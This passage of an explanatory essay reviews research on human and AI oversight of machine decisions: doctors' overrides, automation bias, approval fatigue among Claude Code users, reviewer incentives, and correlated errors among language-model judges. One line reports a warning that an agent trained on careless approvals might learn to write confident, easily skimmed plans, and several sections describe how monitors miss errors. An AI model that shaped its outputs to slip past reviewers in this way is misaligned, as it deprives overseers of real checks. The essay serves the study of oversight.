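A doctor with no extra information would choose the right patient in about 6 of the 12 pairs. The probability of getting 10 or more right by guessing is 79/4,096, or 1.9%, so a doctor who gets that many right probably has extra information.

Alur and colleagues ran the test on 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts, including blood pressure and haemoglobin. Of 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine, 44 were informative, and the doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them. The chance of doing at least that well by tossing a coin is about one in 18 billion.

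These doctors were still no more accurate than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, including 99% of those who needed admission, but only 55% of their decisions were correct. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have included 98% of those who needed admission and been correct 60% of the time. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might have automated the decision and lost whatever the doctors knew.

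The doctors' extra knowledge may have been fairly ordinary. For instance, the score leaves out blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about and a program could read from a list of medicines. The test therefore shows that the doctors knew more than the nine facts in the score, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't have used the same information. Admission can also affect the outcome, since a patient in hospital may get a procedure that a similar patient at home would have managed without. This problem is probably modest, because a different specialist usually decided whether to do the procedure, and the researchers counted discharged patients who came back within 30 days.

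A follow-up, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), extended the idea to groups of cases that look the same to a whole family of models. Algorithms often beat people on average, but human judgement improved the predictions for some groups, and the researchers could identify those groups in advance. This makes it possible to ask for a person's judgement only for the groups where it has helped.

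### Information that doesn't change the decision

Even real information can be useless for a decision. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) points out that an expert's opinion is useful only if it might change what someone does, and proves that its value equals the expected loss from sticking with the machine's choice after hearing the expert.

Suppose a machine puts the risk of disease at 30%. A radiologist's opinion would raise this to 60% in a third of such cases and lower it to 15% in the rest. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the hospital should treat whenever the risk is above 50%. With the machine alone, it treats nobody and makes 300 errors per 1,000 patients. With the radiologist, it treats the 60% group and makes about 233. Now suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm (k = 9). The threshold, 1/(1 + k) as for adding a flag,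 is now 10%. Both groups are above it, so the hospital treats everyone whatever the radiologist says. The opinion no longer improves decisions, although it is just as informative as before.

Shah and colleagues looked for this effect in 500 chest X-rays, using 25 combinations of five radiologists and five conditions. When false alarms and misses were equally bad, the radiologist's opinion tended to be valuable for the decision in the same cases where it improved the prediction, in all 25 combinations. When false alarms were five times as bad as misses, the opinion had any estimated value in only 7 of the 25. Even among the cases where radiologist and machine disagreed most, 97.4% of the opinions would not have changed the decision. A hospital that sends the most disputed scans for review may therefore be using its radiologists' time badly.

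### Which overrides to trust

Adding context improves some decisions and worsens others, depending on the person and the facts they add. The radiologists' extra information came from a medical history, which doctors collect because it bears on the diagnosis and which they are trained to interpret. A bail judge's extra information also includes the defendant's address and race, and the memory of last week's violent case. Overriding the machine is more likely to help when the extra fact has a known connection to the outcome and the machine has only a few inputs. It is more likely to hurt when the fact is merely vivid, or when the reviewer will be blamed for only one kind of error.

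Feedback probably matters too. In laboratory studies reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, ordinary people predicted reoffending fairly well when told after each case whether they had been right, and considerably worse in studies without this feedback. Judges don't get this feedback on defendants they jail, because they never find out how those defendants would have behaved if released.

People can also contribute context without making the final decision. Grove and Lloyd, in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, stress Meehl's distinction between gathering data and combining them. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, staff noted aggravating factors in about 10% of cases, often enough for an algorithm to learn how much they matter. The officer would still have to notice the threat to the victim, but the algorithm could weigh it, so the judge wouldn't have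 to guess.

Meehl's advice to count overrides still applies to the ones that remain. A hospital could record the direction and reason for each override and check the results against the thresholds above. It would need many overrides, because a reviewer with a long-run success rate of 50% will still get 25 or fewer right out of 60 about 12% of the time. Pooling overrides from many reviewers would help the hospital estimate a success rate for each reason, such as "patient takes blood thinners". Some reasons will always be too rare to yield a reliable success rate. For example, a radiologist may reject a result only twice a year because the scan belongs to another patient, and the hospital can accept that override without one.

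## How do human overseers miss machine errors?

Even a complete log of a hospital's overrides omits the machine errors its staff accepted. Psychologists identified most of the reasons people accept such errors long before anyone had to supervise a language model. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where engineers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that this can make the operator's job harder. A firm installs an automatic system because it does the work better than a person, then asks a person to check its work.

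### Vigilance

Bainbridge cited laboratory studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Plants often made operators log readings to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" takes even less thought.

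### One error in 500

A person who reviews outputs one at a time is busier than someone watching a dial, but the errors can be just as rare. Suppose a reviewer approves 100 outputs a day and one in 500 is wrong. That averages one error per five-day week, and 37% of weeks will have none. If a proper check takes three minutes, the reviewer spends 25 hours a week checking. Skimming each output for 30 seconds would save nearly 21 of those hours, and even approving every output unread would be the right decision 99.8% of the time.

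The reviewer's false alarms make things worse. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80% of the errors and wrongly objects to 1% of the correct outputs. That makes about five mistaken objections a week and 0.8 justified ones, so only 14% of the objections are right. A reviewer who keeps hearing that the output was fine will reasonably start to object less often, and so miss more errors.

Reviewers get much less feedback on the errors they miss than on the objections they raise. A colleague usually answers an objection, whereas a missed error may surface months later in another department, or never. The reviewer's manager knows little more, and even a complete record of one month's errors could mislead. If there are four errors that month, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors in the long run will still catch two or fewer about 18% of the time, and one who catches only 40% will catch three or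 more about as often.

People can also misread the feedback they do get. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports on two experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas. An AI labeled patients with a fictitious disease as either highly sensitive or less sensitive to a treatment. In the first experiment, the treatment worked equally well in both groups, but doctors judged it more effective in the group labeled highly sensitive. They made the same mistake in the second experiment, where patients recovered just as often without the treatment.

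### Automation bias

The flight simulator experiments described earlier showed that people follow a wrong instruction from a machine even when their own gauges contradict it. Radiologists do something similar. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

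| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. These numbers don't apply directly to a clinic, because the study used no real system, the error rate was far higher than in practice, and no patient depended on the answers.

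The radiologists in that experiment had a wrong suggestion to disagree with, but when a detector misses a cancer, the overseer sees no flag. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but these are the misses an overseer most needs to catch.

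### Anchoring on the machine's answer

People may also stick close to an answer simply because they saw it first. This effect, called anchoring, does not depend on any special trust in machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) compares marks labelled as a colleague's with marks labelled as an AI grader's, in an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and one of the two labels. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teacher could work out the fair mark by counting. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient.

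When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the harsh one, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the AI label widened this gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the gap was nearly two points under either label, with no significant difference between them.

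Much of the teachers' error therefore had little to do with AI. Anchoring probably caused it, but the experiment couldn't confirm this because it had no group that graded without seeing a mark first. The extra deference to harsh AI marks is harder to explain. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI look competent, but the teachers answered the questions about competence only after grading, and they rated the AI's ability below a colleague's. On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let an AI grade at all, but this reluctance evidently did little to stop them from deferring to its marks.

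### Forty heart recordings

If anchoring is the problem, overseers should do better when they commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. Participants were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

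The researchers had edited the AI's answers so that they got steadily worse. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half classified each recording first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their minds.

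Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only 12.5% of the participants, three in each group, mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about the system had changed, the share rose to 37.5%.

Answering first didn't help overall. In the last block, the people who answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for the others. The AI was wrong every time in that block, so anyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one. This group's unaided answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so the recordings don't seem to have become harder. But their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed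 with the AI.

They also list several limits. Nearly two fifths of the participants were still students. The experiment took place in a laboratory, with no patient to examine or vital signs to consult. The AI's reliability only went down, and quickly, while a real fault might be subtler or come and go. The blocks always came in the same order, so other changes over the session could have contributed to the results. The mismatched pictures appeared only when reliability hit zero, so the researchers can't separate their effects in the last block. Real wards add fatigue and time pressure, which probably make such faults even harder to spot.

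Hospitals have overlooked poor performance on a much larger scale. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. The evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Each doctor had seen only a few of these alerts at a time.

### Losing track of the situation

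Overseers also need situation awareness, an up-to-date grasp of what is happening and what it means. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has left everything to the automatic controls has no such preparation when an alarm goes off, and has to act on whatever the display shows at that moment.

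The controls may also have hidden the problem. If a tank starts to leak, an automatic valve can open a little further to keep the level steady. The dial looks normal until the valve is fully open, and then the level drops quickly.

Coding agents cause a similar loss of awareness. An agent may read dozens of files and revise its plan several times before its supervisor looks at the result. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers became so distant from the code their agents had written that they struggled to find and fix even simple faults. To save time, some assumed the agent had followed its plan, or that code was correct because it passed its tests.

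### Losing the skill

Skills fade when people don't use them. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An experienced operator who has spent years just monitoring may overshoot too, and then can't tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from the last adjustment. Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators, who would not have the chance to learn by running plants manually, as the first people to monitor automated plants had.

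Some direct evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Sánchez found one study, of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out polyps during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after. The patients were not randomly assigned and the periods were short, so a change in who came for a colonoscopy could explain part of the drop.

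*The Institutional Window* (2026) uses a simple model to argue that more reliable AI makes this problem worse. Suppose people learn only from working through cases that the AI gets wrong. Let π be the share of cases it gets wrong, φ the rate at which such cases build skill and γ the rate at which skill fades without practice. To keep their skill constant, people have to work through this share of all cases themselves:

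h = γ / (φπ + γ)

If φ is ten times γ, people must work through 50% of cases when the AI fails on one in 10, 91% when it fails on one in 100, and 98% when it fails on one in 500, at which point the AI saves hardly any work.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. *The Institutional Window* shows that the required share still rises with reliability if those cases teach even slightly less than failures do. But if they teach half as much, the share rises only from about 15% at one failure in 10 to 17% at one in 500. A radiologist surely learns something from reading a scan carefully and finding that the AI was right, so the share needed to keep up the skill is probably much closer to these lower figures.

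### Intervening when the machine is right

Overseers can also reject correct answers. In the first block of the heart sound experiment, participants could have scored 90% by agreeing with the AI every time, but they averaged 81%. They must have rejected between one and two of the AI's nine correct answers on average. The experiment with Greek teachers can't measure this, because every mark in it was wrong.

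The radiologists discussed in the previous section gave the AI's predictions too little weight, although the AI was more accurate than most of them. Something similar may have happened in a trial that Sánchez reviews, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial's researchers suggest that some physicians dismissed correct advice from GPT-4 when it contradicted their first impression, but they didn't test this.

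Operators sometimes take over from a machine for reasons unrelated to a suspected error. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless a manager was present. The job was boring, and running the plant themselves let them use their skills.

A doctor who can't tell which of a machine's answers are wrong will accept some wrong ones and reject some right ones, so these results are compatible with automation bias. A more suspicious doctor would accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones.

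### Approval fatigue

People who supervise AI agents often have to approve each action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when they stop paying close attention to what they approve. At the time, users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a figure of 97%. Gomes and McPeak, who work on the rival coding tool Cursor, also write that people stop reading carefully after enough requests.

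Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that anyone is careless. To test how well people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands. An automated check that the company was about to make the default blocked 89% of them, so the information available to the check was usually enough to identify the danger.

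Testers refused a dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because 83% of the testers who saw the command early also approved it. Many of them probably never expected a request to be dangerous.

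Anthropic published this study to justify replacing human approval with its own product, and the testers weren't working on code they cared about. An engineer maintaining a company's live database might do much better. But ordinary users also seem to find the requests tiresome. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off.

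Careless approvals can distort training just as biased ratings do. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent trained on careless approvals may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim, though they don't claim to have observed this.

### The price of attention

The business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that paying reviewers to be careful gets more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls this the human-AI contracting paradox.

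Suppose the employer pays a bonus R for each output that turns out to be correct. The AI is wrong with probability p, and a careful check catches 80% of its errors. Checking then raises the reviewer's expected pay by 0.8pR. If the reviewer would want at least $1 for the effort of a check, the bonus has to satisfy

0.8pR ≥ 1, or R ≥ 1.25/p

That is $12.50 per correct output when the AI is wrong one time in 10, and $625 when it is wrong one time in 500. In the second case, a reviewer who checked nothing would still collect the $625 on 99.8% of outputs, so nearly all the money would reward the AI's accuracy.

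Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that for any payment linear in the number of correct outputs, the cost grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. Checking only a random sample doesn't help, because the sample contains errors at the same low rate. Other rules based only on accuracy might cost less, but under any of them the required payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero. The minimum that Yin and colleagues prove for these rules rises much more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of 1/p for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk. When the error rate falls from one in 10 to one in 500, 1/p grows by a factor of 50 but its logarithm by a factor of only 2.7.

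The proofs assume that reviewers care only about money and effort, and that the employer can't fine them. A radiologist who dreads missing a cancer has another reason to look carefully. Wharton maintains that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails, but the model doesn't include norms, so it can't establish that. The argument is more convincing for people who label data at home for a few cents an item, since pay is probably their main reason to take care. Employers can also avoid the result by planting known errors, which a later section discusses.

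According to Wharton, a rational manager might delay adopting a better AI, or even choose a less reliable one, to keep reviewers alert. An AI that is weak in predictable places would be a better choice, because reviewers could concentrate on those places.

### Where overseers do catch errors

People often work well with AI when checking its output is quick. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that came to light between screenings were no more common in the AI group, which suggests that the radiologists using AI did not miss more cancers. In a trial of 685 colonoscopies, an AI that highlighted possible polyps raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma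 from 40.4% to 54.8%.

Neither trial counted how many AI errors the doctors caught, so they provide only indirect evidence about oversight. Sánchez suggests that the doctors did well because each flag pointed to one spot, which they could inspect with little effort. Checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, which might explain why GPT-4 helped physicians so little. No one has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results.

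Frequent errors are easier to notice, at least in simple tasks. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned that the AI could make mistakes said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who got no warning. Both groups thought the AI was wrong more than a fifth of the time. The AI in the heart sound experiment was wrong even more often, on 20 of the 40 recordings, yet when asked, only 37.5% of participants said they had noticed its decline. Faint murmurs are hard to judge, and it is hard to recognize an AI's error without being sure of the right answer.

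It also helps if overseers know what they want. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Users can compare a plan with their own intentions, although many of the rejections may reflect a change of mind rather than an error in the plan. Experienced users approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. The difference in interruptions may be slight, since The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from the same study that experienced users don't intervene much more often than newcomers.

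Overseers can miss errors even when checking is easy. The Greek teachers failed to correct marks they could have worked out by counting. In the head scan example, a quick look at what the detector flagged can't reveal the bleeds it missed.

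## When does a second check catch what the first one missed?

A person or a program has to read the scans a detector didn't flag to catch the bleeds it missed. The benefit depends on how often this second reader misses bleeds, and on whether the two readers tend to miss the same ones.

### The rate of shared error

Suppose the detector misses a share p₁ of bleeds and a second reader misses a share p₂. Let E₁ be 1 when the detector misses a bleed and 0 when it catches it, and define E₂ the same way for the second reader. Both readers miss a bleed only when E₁ and E₂ are both 1, so the rate of shared error is the average of E₁ × E₂. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is this average minus p₁p₂. The error correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, each of which is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

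shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that unrelated errors would produce by luck, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each reader misses 10% of bleeds, both standard deviations are 0.3 and the shared error is 0.01 + 0.09ρ:

| Error correlation | Bleeds both readers miss | Share of the detector's misses that the second reader catches |
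|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The correlation between two readers' misses can reach 1 only if their miss rates are equal. If the detector misses 10% of bleeds and the second reader misses 5%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.69. At that maximum, the detector misses every bleed the second reader misses, but the second reader still catches half of the detector's misses.

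These figures assume that the detector doesn't influence the second reader. If the second reader copies the detector's answer on 30% of scans and reads the rest independently, the effect is the same as a correlation of 0.3. The breast-screening readers in the previous section found far fewer of the cancers an AI had missed when they could see its prompts. Copying of this kind probably removed much of their value as a second check.

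Errors can also be correlated when the readers never communicate, because some scans are hard for everyone. Suppose each reader misses 55% of the hardest tenth of bleeds and 5% of the others, which averages 10%. Even if each reader's misses are independent of the other's within each group, both miss the same 3.25% of all bleeds, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.25.

The hospital also needs a rule for disagreements. Here are the results for the earlier 1,000 scans, assuming both readers have 10% error rates and a correlation of 0.3 on bleeds and clean scans alike:

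| Rule | Missed bleeds (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Use the detector alone | 5 | 95 |
| Flag if either reader flags | about 2 | about 155 |
| Flag only if both flag | about 8 | about 35 |

Flagging a case when either reader reports a bleed catches about three more bleeds but adds 60 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Alternatively, a third reader could settle the roughly 126 disagreements. Even if the third reader got every one right, about 37 errors would remain because the first two readers both made them.

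### When a person and a machine beat both

Campagner and colleagues work out when complementarity happens by sorting cases into eight reliance patterns. Each pattern has three digits, which record whether the person's unaided answer, the machine's answer and the final answer were right (1) or wrong (0). The last two columns give the number of cases in two of the seven clinical studies they analysed:

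| Pattern | Name | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Detrimental reliance | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Beneficial under-reliance | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | Detrimental self-reliance | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | Beneficial over-reliance | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | Detrimental over-reliance | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | Beneficial self-reliance | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | Detrimental under-reliance | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | Beneficial reliance | 947 | 6,464 |

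To compare the final answers with the machine's, one can ignore the cases where both were right or both were wrong. The final answers are more accurate than the machine if

101 + 001 > 010 + 110

and more accurate than the person alone if

011 + 001 > 100 + 110

Complementarity requires both conditions. If people always keep an answer that they and the machine agree on, patterns 001 and 110 never occur, and the conditions become 101 > 010 and 011 > 100. The first is the earlier rule that more than half of overrides must be right. The second is that the machine must be right in more than half of the cases where people give way to it.

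In the knee study, the first comparison is 203 against 249, so the radiologists' final answers included 46 more errors than the machine's. The second is 47 against 32, so the machine did help them. The endoscopists met both conditions easily and reached 80% accuracy, compared with 77% for their unaided answers and 73% for the machine. But when both they and the machine were initially wrong, their final answers were still wrong 82% of the time.

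Three of the seven studies showed complementarity, meaning the final answers were more accurate than those of either the clinicians or the machine alone. In the other four, the machine was between 3 and 11 percentage points more accurate than the clinicians, and the accuracy of the final answers fell between the two. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong machine discourages people from correcting it.

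Their counts suggest instead that clinicians were still willing to contradict the machine but held on to too many of their own wrong answers. When the machine was wrong, the radiologists in the knee study kept 202 of their 223 correct answers, or 91%. When the machine was right and they were wrong, they adopted its answer in only 46 of 284 cases, or 16%. In the other three studies without complementarity, clinicians kept about 85% of their correct answers but switched from a wrong answer to the machine's correct one only 34–41% of the time. Committing to an answer first, as clinicians did in all seven studies, may have encouraged them to keep their wrong answers.

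Complementarity is also an incomplete measure of success. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that it can be established only once the right answers are known. Two poor decision-makers can achieve it and still perform poorly together, and it ignores both the size of the gain and the resources needed to achieve it. In one of the three successful studies, final answers were less than two percentage points more accurate than the clinicians' unaided ones, a gain that might not justify the extra time.

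### What theory can guarantee

A natural way to settle a disagreement is to follow whoever is more confident. This can fail even if the person and the machine are both perfectly calibrated. Here is a contrived set of 100 scans:

| Scans | Radiologist's estimated chance of a bleed | Machine's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 80% | Bleed |
| 15 | 80% | 40% | No bleed |
| 15 | 40% | 80% | No bleed |
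| 10 | 40% | 40% | Bleed |

The radiologist gives 75 of the 100 scans an 80% chance of showing a bleed, and 60 of them do. She gives the other 25 a 40% chance, and 10 of them do. The machine is equally well calibrated. Each of them alone classifies 75 scans correctly, but following whichever is more confident on each scan gets only 60 right, and so does averaging their estimates.

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that any fixed rule for turning calibrated estimates into yes-or-no answers will, in some situations, do worse than the least accurate member of the team, unless it essentially always follows the same member. The only exception is that the rule can safely follow a member who gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because a calibrated member who is certain is always right. They therefore suggest letting one side decide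 and the other correct only obvious errors. That is sensible, but people who feel certain are often wrong, so the guarantee doesn't extend to them.

The theorem doesn't apply if the errors are known to be independent, or if someone has learned from past cases how the two sets of estimates relate to the truth. In the example, if the hospital had learned that disagreements usually mean "no bleed", it could flag only the scans where both estimates are above 50%, and get 90 right.

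Learning this takes cases with known answers, which are scarce for new uses of AI. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can be sure of benefiting from an AI without knowing exactly how good it is. If its forecasts have at least some minimum relationship to the truth and its errors aren't positively correlated with the person's, a cautious rule always improves on the person's forecasts. If the errors are positively correlated, there is a guarantee only when

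largest possible error covariance < smallest possible covariance of AI and truth × noise share

where the noise share is the part of the variance in the person's forecasts that is unrelated to the truth. If the AI's covariance with the truth is at least 0.5 and half of the person's variance is noise, the error covariance has to be below 0.25. For a better forecaster, with only 10% noise, it has to be below 0.05. Good forecasters therefore need an AI whose errors are quite unlike their own. This is a condition for a guarantee, though, and an AI that fails it may still help.

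Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.22 between the errors of GPT-5 and human forecasters in predicting the results of social science experiments. The correlation was 0.96 on a set of questions about future events, but that result is somewhat suspect because the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.51, while answering "50%" to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and task, only one produced a negative correlation. In that one, they asked the model to argue against the obvious answer about the experiments. Even then, combining the forecasts reduced the error by only about 6% compared with the recalibrated human forecasts.

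*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) makes a stricter claim that above a critical error correlation, no rule based on the two members' answers and confidence can beat the better member. The paper puts this limit at 0.8 for two members who are each right 80% of the time. But that figure comes from a simplified formula meant only for accuracy near 50%. The paper's more general formula gives 3.2 for the same case, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

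Standard signal detection theory doesn't support a sharp limit either. The possible gain from a second reader shrinks steadily towards zero as the noise in the two readers' evidence becomes more correlated. If two equally good readers combine their evidence, their joint sensitivity (d′) is √(2/(1 + r)) times that of each alone, where r is the correlation of their noise. This factor is above 1 whenever r is below 1. Two readers who are each right 80% of the time could together reach about 88% if their noise is unrelated, 83% if r is 0.5 and just under 81% if r is 0.9.

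### What experiments find

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

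Two tasks from the same experiment show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If people's errors had been unrelated to the AI's, both would have been wrong on about 5% of the birds and 12% of the reviews. Choosing the right answer every time they disagreed would then have raised accuracy on either task about 14 or 15 points above whichever of the two was better. People achieved much of that gain on birds and none of it on reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. On reviews, people were barely better than chance, so they had little basis for judging which of the AI's answers were wrong.

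Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of which were not in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few studies test the AI by itself. The human checks on the agents' work were also small in scale, but it is reassuring that the results match those of the earlier review, which people conducted.

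In the newer studies, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. The studies differed in many other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause. It is a plausible one, though, because people who do a separate part of the task don't have to work out which of the AI's answers to reject.

### When one machine checks another

One language model can check another cheaply and quickly, without the lapses that boredom causes in people, but different models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and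 also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models. Its measure extends error consistency by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probabilities models give to each option. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The paper also found that AI graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues describe one way this can happen, which is that a grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given that answer itself.

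Correlation also limits what a company gains from adding more checkers. For k checkers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes that would be equally informative is roughly

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best member beat the panel. Kohli counted the majority answer from 100 people as correct, and many of the questions were ambiguous, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable opinions.

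Panels can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels. By the same formula, the panel was worth about 2.6 votes, yet it did better than any single member. Before paying for the extra models, a company would have to compare the panel with the panel's best member on the company's own task.

You can't tell from the correlations between pairs of checkers how often all of them fail at once. Suppose three checkers each miss 100 of 1,000 bleeds, and each pair shares 20 misses. All three may have missed the same 20 bleeds, or there may be no bleed that all three missed. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases, but in the first, nobody can find those 20 bleeds by choosing among the checkers' answers, because every checker missed them.

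Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems. That is 5.2% of the total, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of language models. No method of choosing among their answers could therefore exceed 94.8% accuracy. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on 17 problems, some of which may have had faulty answer keys.

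### Why accuracy can matter more than diversity

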